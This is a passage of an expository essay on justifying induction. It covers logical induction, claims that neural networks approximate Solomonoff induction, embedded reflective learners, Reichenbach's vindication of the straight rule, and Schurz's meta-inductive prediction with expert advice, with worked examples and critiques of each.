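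Suppose the algorithm kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for large *n*. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader could sell these shares at an average profit of about 20 cents each, without limit. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm's beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure in the limit. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because the beliefs are computable on any given day but their limit is not. Putnam's sequence defeats forecasts that have a deadline. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) accordingly claims universal induction only "given enough time to think".

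The guarantee's weak point for a user is timing, because the criterion allows a trader any finite profit and so, by itself, sets no limit on the errors before a given date. The 2016 paper acknowledges poor convergence bounds and inefficient use of resources, and describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is still a useful example because it shows that a computable method can have a universal guarantee if the guarantee doesn't have to take effect by any particular time.

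### Do neural networks approximate the ideal?

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff induction, as Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues did in 2024 using the output of randomly generated programs run for a limited number of steps. A network that imitated this source perfectly would be a time-limited mixture, much like the one with 20-bit programs, and would have the same restricted kind of guarantee. The guarantee extends to an imperfect network only to the extent that we know how much greater its loss is than the mixture's.

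Other researchers look for a resemblance in networks that nobody designed for the purpose. In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues repeatedly gave a standard fully connected network random parameters and counted how often it computed each Boolean function, which turns a set of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The frequencies roughly followed 2<sup>−*K̃*</sup>, where *K̃* measures the function's complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, a common way of shrinking files. If the match were exact, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would come up about a million times as often as one with 40 bits. The pattern didn't depend much on how they drew the parameters.

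This is evidence about the network's prior because the researchers used a complexity measure defined independently of the network. But it is evidence of a preference for what Lempel–Ziv compresses well, and Lempel–Ziv complexity can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a Lempel–Ziv program can barely compress a million binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. Mingard and colleagues mention only a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg thinks even this comparison adds little.

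Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. They describe a text by a program made up of the model's weights, a compressed version of the text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. Summing 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> over all the seeds gives a prior *M̄*, which can't exceed *M* because its sum includes only some of the programs in the sum for *M*. Lower training loss shortens the compressed texts and so increases *M̄*, which they interpret as *M̄* approaching *M*.

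The programs are short only because Wan and Mei build the trained weights into the reference machine. Any predictor would look close to ideal if its code were built into the machine. The weights of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters take up about 112 billion bits, and the invariance theorem allows program lengths on this machine and an ordinary one to differ by about that much.

Wan and Mei's argument also has a gap on the machine they chose. Their compressed text uses about two bits per token (a word or part of a word) more than the model's log loss, so *M̄* falls below the model's own probability by a further factor of about four with every token. *M* on the same machine dominates the model, so it never falls below a fixed fraction of the model's probability. Over 1,000 tokens, *M̄* is therefore about 2,000 bits short of *M*, apart from a constant, and the gap keeps growing. Wan and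 Mei rescale the next-token probabilities, which removes the factor of four but leaves the model's own forecast.

Their experiments address a different question, how to choose ten worked examples for a model's prompt. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification. In all 12 comparisons, examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability worked better than examples on which it had been confident, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This may be useful for writing prompts, but many accounts of learning would predict that surprising examples teach more, so the result isn't specific evidence for Solomonoff induction.

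Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. For any predictor, one can define a universal machine and a set of limits such that the predictor is the only program the machine runs within those limits. Calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies the machine and the size of the error. The study of Boolean functions partly meets this requirement by fixing a compressor in advance. An approximation does get closer to the ideal as its limits grow, but this is true for every choice of machine, so it gives no reason to prefer one finite approximation to another.

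### A learner inside the world it predicts

The theorems so far also assume that the source does not depend on the learner. But a built learner is part of the world, where people read its forecasts and other machines may try to predict its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls a learner *decoupled* if its hypotheses describe only its surroundings, and *embedded* if they also include the learner itself.

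A learner has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the true environment. This requirement is hard to meet when the environment contains a similar learner. The mixture of 20-bit programs needs up to two trillion steps to make one forecast but allows each hypothesis only a million, so no hypothesis can run a copy of the mixture. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the copy then needs more steps too. Solomonoff's mixture has the same problem with computability instead of running time. Its hypotheses are lower semicomputable, but its forecasts generally aren't, so a world containing an agent that uses those forecasts generally isn't either.

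Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't work either. Suppose two agents each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. If the first agent's strategy isn't on the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, so it may choose a different strategy that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that strategy may change the first agent's choice, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of agents who reason with that class.

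Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Each hypothesis is a program that describes an entire universe, including the agent, and can consult the oracle. The Reflective Universal Inductor is a mixture of all these programs, and the oracle answers questions about its forecasts. This definition is circular, because the programs and the oracle depend on each other, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists. The inductor's forecasts then converge on the truth in every universe in the class, including those whose inhabitants use the same inductor.

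A universe could query the oracle for the bit the inductor favors and output the other one, as in Putnam's argument. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random. The universe's next bit is then random too, so a forecast of about ½ is correct.

Even in theory, the solution requires all the agents to share one prior, and it limits how many times each can consult the oracle per action, so each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An older construction, the *reflective oracle*, allows different priors and unlimited planning, but it assigns arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish. No computer could produce the new oracle's answers, because they would give a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, and Putnam showed that no such predictor exists.

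## Reichenbach's pragmatic case for induction

A convergence theorem is of little use to someone who can't defend the assumption that the world is among the learner's hypotheses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without any such assumption, in books of 1938 and 1949. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an excerpt from the earlier book, he agrees with Hume that nobody can prove an inductive conclusion true, but thinks Hume "demanded too much" in asking for a proof. A doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient still has reason enough to operate if she knows that nothing else could. In the same way, Reichenbach wants to show that induction will work if any method will. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the doctor's knowledge comes by induction from earlier patients, and a general justification of induction can't rely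 on induction.

Feigl called this kind of justification *vindication* and contrasted it with *validation*, as Psillos and Stergiou explain in their encyclopedia article *The Problem of Induction*. We validate a rule by deriving it from a more basic principle, and vindicate it by showing that it serves a purpose. For example, the logical rule that infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B" serves the purpose of never leading from truths to a falsehood, as we can prove by checking the possible cases. Everyday vindications usually rest on evidence. In Feigl's example, a prospector is irrational to dig where he has no reason to expect gold. Using evidence of this sort to vindicate induction as a whole would be circular, so Feigl calls its vindication a "limiting or degenerate case of justification".

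### The straight rule and the argument by cases

Reichenbach identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, so he took the aim of induction to be finding those frequencies. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 people to eat a death cap mushroom die (an example from Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*). Under the *straight rule*, we expect the long-run frequency to equal the observed one, here 0.8, and revise the figure as new cases come in.

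Let *f<sub>n</sub>* be the observed frequency after *n* cases. It has the limit *p* if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a number *N* such that

$$|f_n-p|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } n\ge N.$$

The straight rule's estimate after *n* cases is *f<sub>n</sub>*. If *f<sub>n</sub>* has a limit, the estimate eventually comes within any chosen margin of it and stays there. This follows from the definition of a limit alone, so it doesn't matter whether the cases are independent or what produces them. If someone always added 0.1 to the observed frequency, their estimates would converge to a value 0.1 above the limit.

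Reichenbach then argues that if the frequency has a limit, the straight rule will find it, and if it has none, every method fails because there is nothing to find. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) presents this argument in a table that the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew up in 1974, in which a "uniform" world is one where frequencies have limits.

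| | Uniform world | Non-uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Succeeds | Fails |
| Any other method | Succeeds or fails | Fails |

Induction does at least as well as the alternative in both kinds of world, so we can prefer it without knowing which kind we live in.

Salmon objected that uniformity is a matter of degree. *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* (Shaffer 2019) rebuilds the argument with a scale of uniformity from 0 to 1 and finds that the conclusion still follows. But the new version assumes much of what the argument was supposed to establish, because one of its premises is that scientific induction beats chance in any world uniform enough for some inductive rule to do so.

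### Rival rules with the same limit

Other rules have the same guarantee as the straight rule. One is "observed frequency plus 40/*n*". After 60 successes in 100 trials it gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so it predicts that practically every later trial will succeed. If the observed frequency stays at 0.6, the rule gives 0.64 after 1,000 trials and 0.604 after 10,000. Because the correction shrinks to zero, the rule converges to the limit whenever the straight rule does, and the argument by cases vindicates it equally well.

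Any other correction that shrinks to zero would also work, so there are infinitely many such rules. One of them gives 0 for the first billion trials, whatever happens, and the observed frequency afterwards. A rule that gives the observed frequency for a billion trials and then 0 forever has no vindication. Yet someone who will only ever see a million trials should much prefer it, because over that period it is identical to the straight rule. Psillos and Stergiou, citing Clark Glymour, defend long-run success as a minimum requirement by arguing that a method without it can't succeed in the short run either, but this example shows that it can.

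Some of the rivals are sensible. Laplace's rule, the forecast from a uniform prior over coin biases, adds (1 − 2*f<sub>n</sub>*)/(*n* + 2) to the straight rule's estimate. After one success in one trial, the straight rule gives 1 and Laplace's rule gives 2/3, which most people would find more reasonable. Other priors produce other rivals, such as a learner that starts as if it had already seen a million successes. It gives 0.99996 after 60 successes in 100 trials, and it converges to the right limit too. Choosing among the vindicated rules therefore brings back the problem of choosing a prior, and the argument by cases doesn't help with it.

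Reichenbach knew about the rival rules. According to Henderson, he preferred the straight rule because it is easier to handle and carries the "smallest risk", since an arbitrary correction might delay convergence. But he accepted that this simplicity has no bearing on truth, and an arbitrary correction might also speed up convergence. Franz Huber, whom Psillos and Stergiou also cite, compares the rules to alternative systems of deductive logic, any of which will do. The comparison fails where it matters to a user, because alternative systems of classical logic allow the same inferences, whereas one rule here can give 0.6 and another 1.0 on the same data.

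In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon (1963) tried to exclude the rivals with two extra requirements. The *normalizing conditions* require that the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The rule with 40/*n* violates them: after 60 successes and 40 failures, it gives 1.0 for success and 0.8 for failure. The *criterion of linguistic invariance* requires that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. Laplace's rule violates this criterion because, in its general form, it adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. If a die lands on six 60 times in 100 rolls, the rule's estimate for six is 61/102, or about 0.60, when we distinguish only "six" from "not six", but 61/106, or about 0.58, when we distinguish all six faces.

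Neither requirement follows from the aim of finding the limit, because rules that break them find it anyway. It is still reasonable to reject estimates that add up to 1.8, since they can't all be right. The straight rule also has trouble with changes of language. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things that we observe before some future date and blue things that we don't. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so under the straight rule we should expect both patterns to continue, but emeralds that we first observe after that date can't be both. Salmon argued that the straight rule avoids contradiction if we suitably restrict the predicates we use with it. However, a preference for "green" over "grue" is an inductive bias, and inductive biases were what needed justification.

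### The clairvoyant

The table is also wrong to say that every method fails in a non-uniform world. Imagine a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, in which each block is twice as long as the one before. The frequency of 1s swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so it has no limit. Someone who always guesses whichever bit has been more common so far will be wrong for about the first third of each block. Yet a very short program predicts every bit correctly. (Solomonoff's mixture would learn this pattern, and Sterkenburg compares its optimality to a vindication of Reichenbach's kind.)

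Paul Hertz raised the objection in 1936, and philosophers usually illustrate it with a clairvoyant who foresees each event in a world without stable frequencies. Reichenbach replied that the clairvoyant's successes and failures form a series of their own. If the clairvoyant has been right 950 times out of 1,000, the straight rule puts their long-run success rate at 0.95, so someone who reasons inductively will learn to follow the clairvoyant.

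Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, notes that this reply applies the straight rule both to events and to methods of predicting them, and doubts that Reichenbach could have combined the two as he wanted. When applied to events, the rule still estimates a frequency that doesn't exist. Someone who switches to the clairvoyant's forecasts is using a new method, which the argument by cases doesn't cover. Bakshi notes that Reichenbach didn't argue that anyone could carry out such a strategy. For instance, he left open what to do when several clairvoyants keep overtaking one another. Proofs that a strategy can handle this came decades later, from machine learning.

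Reichenbach also claimed that any successful method must have a success rate with a limit. Briesen considers a method whose success rate swings between 81% and 99% forever. That rate has no limit, but the method would clearly be worth following. One of Briesen's suggestions is to relax the definition so that a frequency only has to stay within a fixed margin of some value.

Briesen thinks Reichenbach's reply can work with the straight rule alone if the aim changes from predicting events to finding a reliable method. Suppose a method is reliable if its long-run success rate is above 80%. If a reliable method exists, applying the straight rule to its record will eventually reveal it. If none exists, nobody can find one, not even a clairvoyant. This change of aim corrects the false entry in the table. To justify ordinary scientific induction, Briesen then adds the empirical premise that science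 has a better record than its competitors.

However, the rival rules cause the same trouble at this level. If a method has been right 45 times in 100, the straight rule puts its success rate at 0.45, but a rival that adds 40/*n* puts it at 0.85, which is enough to call the method reliable. Briesen replies to the general problem that the straight rule is simpler than its rivals and that they work only because they approach it. That is true in the limit, but it doesn't show that the straight rule is closer to the truth after 100 trials.

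### Relying on a vindicated method

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a system set drug doses, and the system's designers can prove that it will eventually find the right dose if any method can. The proof gives the hospital a reason to prefer this system to one that might never find the right dose. It doesn't show that the hospital should use either, because the table leaves out the option of making no prediction. Reichenbach compared us to a man fishing in unknown waters, who should cast his net because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. Marc Lange objects, Henderson reports, that this assumes casting the net has no drawbacks. If wrong predictions do harm, abstaining is better than induction in a non-uniform world, so induction is no longer at least as good as every alternative in both columns. Briesen answers that we often have to predict to survive. This is a good answer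 for people in general, but not for the hospital, which can leave the doses to its doctors.

The proof also sets no deadline for the system to succeed. Suppose a machine works for its first million uses and fails every time after that. Its long-run success rate is 0, but the straight rule gives 1 after a million uses, 0.5 after two million and 0.01 after 100 million. These estimates satisfy the guarantee because they approach 0. Reichenbach responded by replacing the mathematical limit with a *practical limit*, a frequency that roughly settles within a period people can observe. He argued that if it settles too late for us, every method fails and we have lost nothing by trying. This rules out a correction that lasts for a billion trials, but a user still can't tell from a record whether the frequency has settled.

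Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledges that Reichenbach's arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers. Kelly (1991), in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, also says that the vindication has almost no following, but credits it with inspiring learning theory. Kelly's efficiency theorem belongs to that tradition and adds aims beyond eventually finding the truth, because that aim alone allows almost any behavior before the truth is found.

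Laurence BonJour complained that a vindication gives no reason to think any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Reichenbach had already conceded this. He called the straight rule's estimate a *blind posit*, a bet that we treat as true without knowing how good it is. He thought it was the best bet available but might still be a poor one.

One of Reichenbach's own examples shows that we need a prior to judge such a bet. Three urns contain white balls in the proportions 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. We pick an urn at random, draw four times, replacing the ball each time, and get three white balls. The straight rule gives a proportion of 3/4, and Bayes' rule gives this answer a probability of 27/46, or about 59%. Now suppose there are twenty urns, nineteen with the proportion 1/4 and one with 3/4. After the same four draws, the straight rule still gives 3/4, but its probability falls to 9/28, or about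 32%, and 1/4 becomes the better bet. We can calculate these probabilities only because we know the mix of urns. Reichenbach thought we could sometimes estimate such a mix from wider experience, but only by making further blind posits about that experience.

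## Matching the best available method

Reichenbach's reply to the clairvoyant needed a proof that following methods with good track records works. Gerhard Schurz found one in a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, and built a defence of induction on it in a series of papers and a 2019 book. He calls the strategy *meta-induction*, which means predicting by weighting the available methods according to their past success. He calls ordinary induction, which extends patterns in the events themselves, *object-induction*.

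### The prediction game

The proof concerns a game with *m* methods and a meta-inductive learner. In each round, every method forecasts the value of the next event, and the learner sees these forecasts before making its own. Forecasts and events both take values between 0 and 1. Each forecast then receives a loss from 0 to 1, such as its distance from the event's value. A method's success rate is 1 minus its average loss so far.

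The methods can be anything, including clairvoyants and people trying to mislead the learner. They only have to be *accessible*, meaning the learner can see their forecasts and keep a record of their performance. Schurz (2024) explains in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* that the learner doesn't have to understand how they work.

The loss must also be *convex*, which means that the loss of a weighted average of forecasts is never more than the weighted average of their losses. Squared error is an example. If the outcome is 1, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 have losses of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while the average forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

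The obvious strategy is to copy whichever method has the best record, but an opponent can exploit it by making each new leader fail. The learner does better by averaging. One version weights each method by its *attractivity*, which is the learner's regret against that method, or zero if the regret is negative. If *L<sub>n</sub>* is total loss after *n* rounds and *p<sub>n</sub>*<sub>+1</sub>(*i*) is method *i*'s next forecast, the learner's forecast is

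$$p_{n+1}=\frac{\sum_i a_n(i)\,p_{n+1}(i)}{\sum_i a_n(i)},\qquad a_n(i)=\max\{0,\;L_n(\text{learner})-L_n(i)\}.$$

When all the attractivities are zero, the learner can take a plain average. Writing *s<sub>n</sub>* for the success rate after *n* rounds, the guarantee is that

$$\max_i s_n(i)-s_n(\text{learner})\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

for every sequence of events and every *n*. Sterkenburg states the same bound in terms of losses. (Bakshi prints the inequality with the two success rates the other way round but without the minus sign this requires, so that the learner appears to beat every method.)

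Suppose there are two methods, "always 1" and "always 0", and the events are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The loss is the distance between forecast and event. The last column gives the forecast of someone who copies the leader and chooses "always 1" when they tie.

| Round | Attractivity of "always 1" | Attractivity of "always 0" | Learner's forecast | Event | Learner's loss | Forecast from copying the leader |
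|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The learner loses 4.25 points in total, each method loses 3, and copying the leader loses all 6. The learner's success rate is therefore 0.21 below that of each method, within the limit of √(2/6), or 0.58. If the alternation continues for 1,000 rounds, the learner loses about 516 points, each method loses 500, and copying the leader loses all 1,000. The learner's success rate is then about 0.016 below that of each method.

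The learner doesn't detect that the events alternate, because neither method does. Its success rate approaches one half, which is as good as either method but only as good as random guessing.

### Why the bound holds

To prove this, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the learner's loss minus method *i*'s loss in any given round, so *r<sub>i</sub>* lies between −1 and 1. Because the loss is convex, the learner's loss is at most the weighted average of the methods' losses, so the sum of *a<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>* over all methods is at most zero.

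The sum of the squared attractivities grows by at most *m* per round. After a round, a method with attractivity *a<sub>i</sub>* contributes at most (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i</sub>*)² = *a<sub>i</sub>*² + 2*a<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>* + *r<sub>i</sub>*². Across all *m* methods, the middle terms add up to zero or less, and each *r<sub>i</sub>*² is at most 1. After *n* rounds the sum is therefore at most *mn*, so no single attractivity can exceed √(*mn*). Dividing by *n* gives the bound. The argument does not depend on where the events come from.

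With ten methods, the learner's success rate is at most 0.1 below the best method's after 1,000 rounds and at most 0.01 below it after 100,000. But the maximum total loss grows from 100 points to 1,000.

Other weights give a tighter bound when there are many methods. Schurz's preferred version gives each method a weight that grows exponentially with its total success, and the shortfall is then at most 1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*) for *m* methods and *n* rounds. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.085, only slightly better than the 0.1 from √(*m*/*n*). For 1,000 methods and the same number of rounds, it is 0.15, whereas √(*m*/*n*) is 1, which guarantees nothing.

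Sterkenburg notes that no strategy can improve on the order of √(ln *m*/*n*) for all convex bounded losses. This is because some methods can do well by luck. Suppose the events are fair coin tosses and ten methods guess at random. Every learner has an expected success rate of one half, but the luckiest of the ten methods will have a rate of about 0.524 after 1,000 rounds. With squared error or log loss, the learner can keep its total regret below a constant multiple of ln *m*, however many rounds there are. For log loss, this learner is a Bayesian mixture that gives the methods equal weight, and the guarantee is again the dominance bound.

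As with the accessibility-based bound, the guarantee fails if every forecast must be 0 or 1, because an opponent can then contradict every guess. One remedy is to choose at random, with probabilities given by the weights, but the bound then holds only for the expected loss and assumes that the random choice doesn't affect the events. Schurz prefers a group of meta-inductive learners whose guesses together approximate the weighted average. This protects the group's average success, but it is little help to a doctor who has to make one decision about one patient.

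### From methods back to events

Schurz's argument needs a second, empirical step to favor science over astrology, because meta-induction doesn't do so by itself. So far, object-inductive methods have been far more successful than non-inductive ones in many fields, and no non-inductive method has done significantly better than all of them in any field. Meta-induction therefore gives object-induction the most weight at present. Schurz thinks the first step answers Hume's charge of circularity, because the case for following track records is now a theorem.

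As Sterkenburg points out, the method with the most weight may not determine the forecast. Suppose object-induction is one of 1,001 methods, and after 1,000 rounds its success rate is two percentage points above that of every rival. Under Schurz's exponential weights, it has about 110 times the weight of any one rival but only about 10% of the total. If the rivals all agree on the opposite forecast, the learner goes with them. With a lead of five percentage points, object-induction has over 99% of the weight. The second step therefore requires the premise that science has outperformed its rivals by a wide margin. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this is true, and it seems more plausible for eclipses than for share prices.

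Leah Henderson thinks even the wide margin is not enough. A stopped clock agrees with a working one twice a day, but this doesn't make it reasonable to consult the stopped clock. Similarly, object-induction doesn't inherit meta-induction's justification just because the two happen to give nearly the same forecast today. In a reply, *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz agrees that the condition Henderson identifies is too strong to be plausible, but maintains that the argument needs only a much weaker one.

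For someone who wants a number to act on, the dispute matters less than it seems. If we know that the two clocks agree now, we can read the time from either, but we still need the working clock because checking it is how we know they agree. Similarly, a user who has reason to follow the meta-inductive forecast has reason to use the same number when it comes from object-induction, for as long as the comparison continues.

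### Pools that grow

The theorem covers a fixed, finite pool of methods, but people keep inventing new ones. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no strategy can be optimal for infinite pools in general. Sterkenburg added in 2019 that Schurz's argument needs a kind of optimality that can handle a growing pool, because a justification relative to today's methods may fail when new ones are added.

Suppose the pool contains one method for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* bits, and each method just predicts its own sequence. Whichever sequence occurs, one method predicts it perfectly. No learner can guarantee a matching record, because for every learner there is a sequence on which it loses at least half a point per round.

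Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools that grow without limit, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with time. The original bound, 1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*), suggests why this condition is needed. If the pool has *n*² methods after *n* rounds, the bound is 0.21 at round 1,000, with a million methods, and 0.027 at round 100,000, with ten billion. (These figures treat all the methods as if they had been present from the start.) If the pool doubles every round, the bound never falls below 1. The paper also covers some infinite pools by counting methods that make the same predictions as one, as long as the number of distinct groups grows more slowly than time.

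This answers Arnold for any pool of methods that people could keep track of. It is less helpful with a newly invented method, which has no record, so someone must choose its starting weight. The learner may be slow to benefit from the method if that weight is very low, and will follow it before there is evidence that it works if the weight is high.

### Rivals with the same record

We can't say that induction has the best record unless we can first identify which method is induction. Bakshi calls this the *identification problem*. Schurz and Paul Thorn proposed using John Norton's answer, which is that there is no universal rule of induction and that local facts about each subject determine which inferences are good. Bakshi objects that this conflicts with meta-induction, because Norton does not judge inferences by their track records. For example, Marie Curie's inference that radium chloride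 has the same crystalline form as barium chloride was good by Norton's standard because a known principle of crystallography supported it. Meta-induction would not have selected it, because it had no record of success yet.

Sterkenburg leaves the method undefined. Most people agree that scientific practice exists, that it differs from reading horoscopes, and that it has made better predictions. The argument relies only on this record of predictions, just as we can compare two doctors without knowing how either of them reaches a diagnosis. This seems right, and it applies even more easily to machines, because a particular program produced each forecast.

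Bakshi's second objection, the *indetermination problem*, is more serious. Suppose one method has agreed with object-induction in every round so far but will predict the opposite in the next one. Another will depart from it in the round after next, and so on. These methods, modelled on Goodman's "grue", all have the same record as object-induction, so meta-induction must give them all the same weight as object-induction. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction can't justify following object-induction even for the next forecast.

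The forecast depends entirely on which of these methods are in the pool. Suppose that object-induction predicts 1 for the next event.

| Methods in the pool, all with the same record | Forecast for the next event |
|---|---|
| Object-induction alone | 1 |
| Object-induction and the rival that departs from it next round | 0.5 |
| Object-induction and nine rivals, departing one at a time over the next nine rounds | 0.9 |
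| Every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement over the next ten rounds (1,024 methods) | 0.5 |

The bound holds in all four cases. In the last, the learner has learned nothing about the next event from a long record, just as a learner that weighted all functions equally learned nothing in the example with 19 inputs.

Schurz proposes leaving such methods out of the pool because they are algorithmically more complex and so less natural. Bakshi answers that excluding a method amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which assumes that it won't turn out to be the one that predicts correctly. The approach was supposed to need no such assumptions about the world. Schurz gives a better reply in the 2022 paper, which extends the optimality theorem to sequences of methods. A Goodman-style rival is such a sequence, for example object-induction until Tuesday and its opposite afterwards. Schurz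 shows that a learner can match all such sequences in the long run by tracking only the basic methods, if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

So the rivals don't undermine the guarantee. If one of them turns out to be right, the learner will catch up. But the user asked about Tuesday, and Bakshi is right that the record isn't enough to answer that. Whoever draws up the pool answers it by choosing which methods to include, and that choice acts as a prior. Equal weights don't avoid this, because they depend on how we count the methods. If we add nine near-copies of one method, its forecasts get about ten times the influence of a rival with an equal record. Sterkenburg argues for equal weights because they give the strongest guarantee that holds uniformly for every method in the pool. That is a good reason once we have the pool, but it doesn't help us choose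 what to put in it.

### Does the guarantee assume a prior over worlds?

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a method that is optimal everywhere. If all binary sequences are equally probable, every forecaster, including meta-induction, has an expected success rate of one half, measured by the distance between forecast and event. Schurz objects that this result assumes a prior that is hostile to learning. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems aren't limited to a uniform prior. Loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" for which one algorithm generalizes better than another as priors for which it does worse.

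Wolpert also thought Schurz was relying on a prior of his own, one that treats all long-run frequencies as equally likely. Schurz replies that meta-induction doesn't depend on any prior. He adds that counting priors, or averaging over them, only brings back the uniform prior at a higher level. For instance, if every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half.

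Schurz is clearly right about the bound. The proof uses no probabilities, and the bound holds for each sequence separately, so it also holds on average under any prior. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it measures the learner against whichever method turns out to be best. In the example with ten random guessers, the learner and every method have the same expected success rate, but the luckiest method finishes ahead.

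Readers may take the theorem to show that meta-induction will probably predict better than some other strategy. Wolpert's point does apply to this stronger claim, because "probably" requires a probability distribution over sequences. Under some distributions, a user would do better to follow one particular method from the beginning and ignore the records.

### From the next case to general laws

Sterkenburg argues that even if the second step succeeds, it justifies following object-induction only for now, since the method's record could deteriorate. Schurz separates this objection into two complaints. The first is that the justification depends on present evidence, which he accepts because this is true of every scientific theory. The second is that the justification covers only the next event, whereas we also want to rely on general laws.

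His 2024 paper tries to meet the second complaint by looking for *exchangeability*. A forecaster's probabilities are exchangeable if they depend on how often something has happened and not on the order in which it happened. After seeing two black ravens and one white one, for example, such a forecaster gives the same probability that another raven is black, whichever of the three was white. This amounts to treating the cases as repetitions of one stable process. Schurz argues that we may believe in exchangeability if three conditions hold:

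1. The meta-inductive forecasts turn out to be approximately exchangeable in every game played so far.
2. There have been enough games, with varied sequences and varied gaps between the evidence and the predicted event, to prevent anyone from producing this result artificially.
3. The pool includes a basic inductive method, such as the straight rule, and also methods that always give a high probability to one particular outcome, which would reveal a change in the underlying chances.

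Researchers can test methods over long gaps without waiting by using them to "predict" past events that the methods' designers didn't use. One of Schurz's examples is ice ages, which come about every 100,000 years.

The third condition relies on the straight rule gaining weight over worse methods when the events come from a stable process. Schurz illustrates this with an event that has a 70% chance, a pool of 100 methods, and another method that matches the straight rule except in 40% of rounds, when its forecast is off by 0.2. He calculates that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has at least 11,638 times the other method's weight. This figure is too high. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, against 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, so each bad forecast adds 0.04 to the expected error. The proof uses 0.124 because it keeps a term that should cancel. With the correct value,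 the ratio is about 19 to 1 after 1,000 rounds and about 16,000 to 1 after 10,000. The straight rule still gains a large advantage, but it needs roughly ten times as much data as the paper suggests.

Schurz claims only that this supports what he calls *weak generalizations*, which cover the periods over which we can assess predictions. "All ravens are black" is one, since mutations could change their color. "All salt dissolves in water" is instead a law meant to hold for all time, and Schurz thinks accepting it as true requires a further inference to the best explanation, which meta-induction can't justify.

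Even the weak version needs an extra assumption to rule out Goodman-style rivals. Games with 50-year gaps test whether a method works over 50 years, but they don't test a method that changes its forecasts in 2040. Schurz ignores such methods because they become more complicated with every new test and nobody could keep track of them all. This is a sensible way to choose a pool, but it is a preference for simple methods, and Bakshi's objection applies to it too.

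### One learner or several

The theorem guarantees very little about a single learner with a fixed prior. In the game, that learner is one of the methods, and the guarantee applies to the strategy that compares them. If the pool has one member, the bound guarantees only that the user will do as well as the learner they already have. A Bayesian mixture has a guarantee relative to its own hypotheses, but not relative to other learners to which its prior assigns low probability.

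A user who runs several learners side by side gets a stronger guarantee. Suppose a hospital has three systems that forecast how patients will respond to a drug, and it records each patient's outcome. After 1,000 patients, the weighted forecast's success rate is at most 0.055 below that of the best system, whichever that is and however strange its prior. The hospital can also include its doctors' own forecasts as a fourth method. This raises the limit to 0.063 but ensures that the weighted forecast can't do much worse than the doctors, as measured by the chosen loss.

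The hospital may decide that the best available forecasts aren't good enough. Schurz says that if the optimal method is only slightly better than guessing, a rational person can use it and still suspend judgement about what it predicts. He derives a reason to believe meta-inductive probabilities only for someone who has to act on one of the available forecasts.

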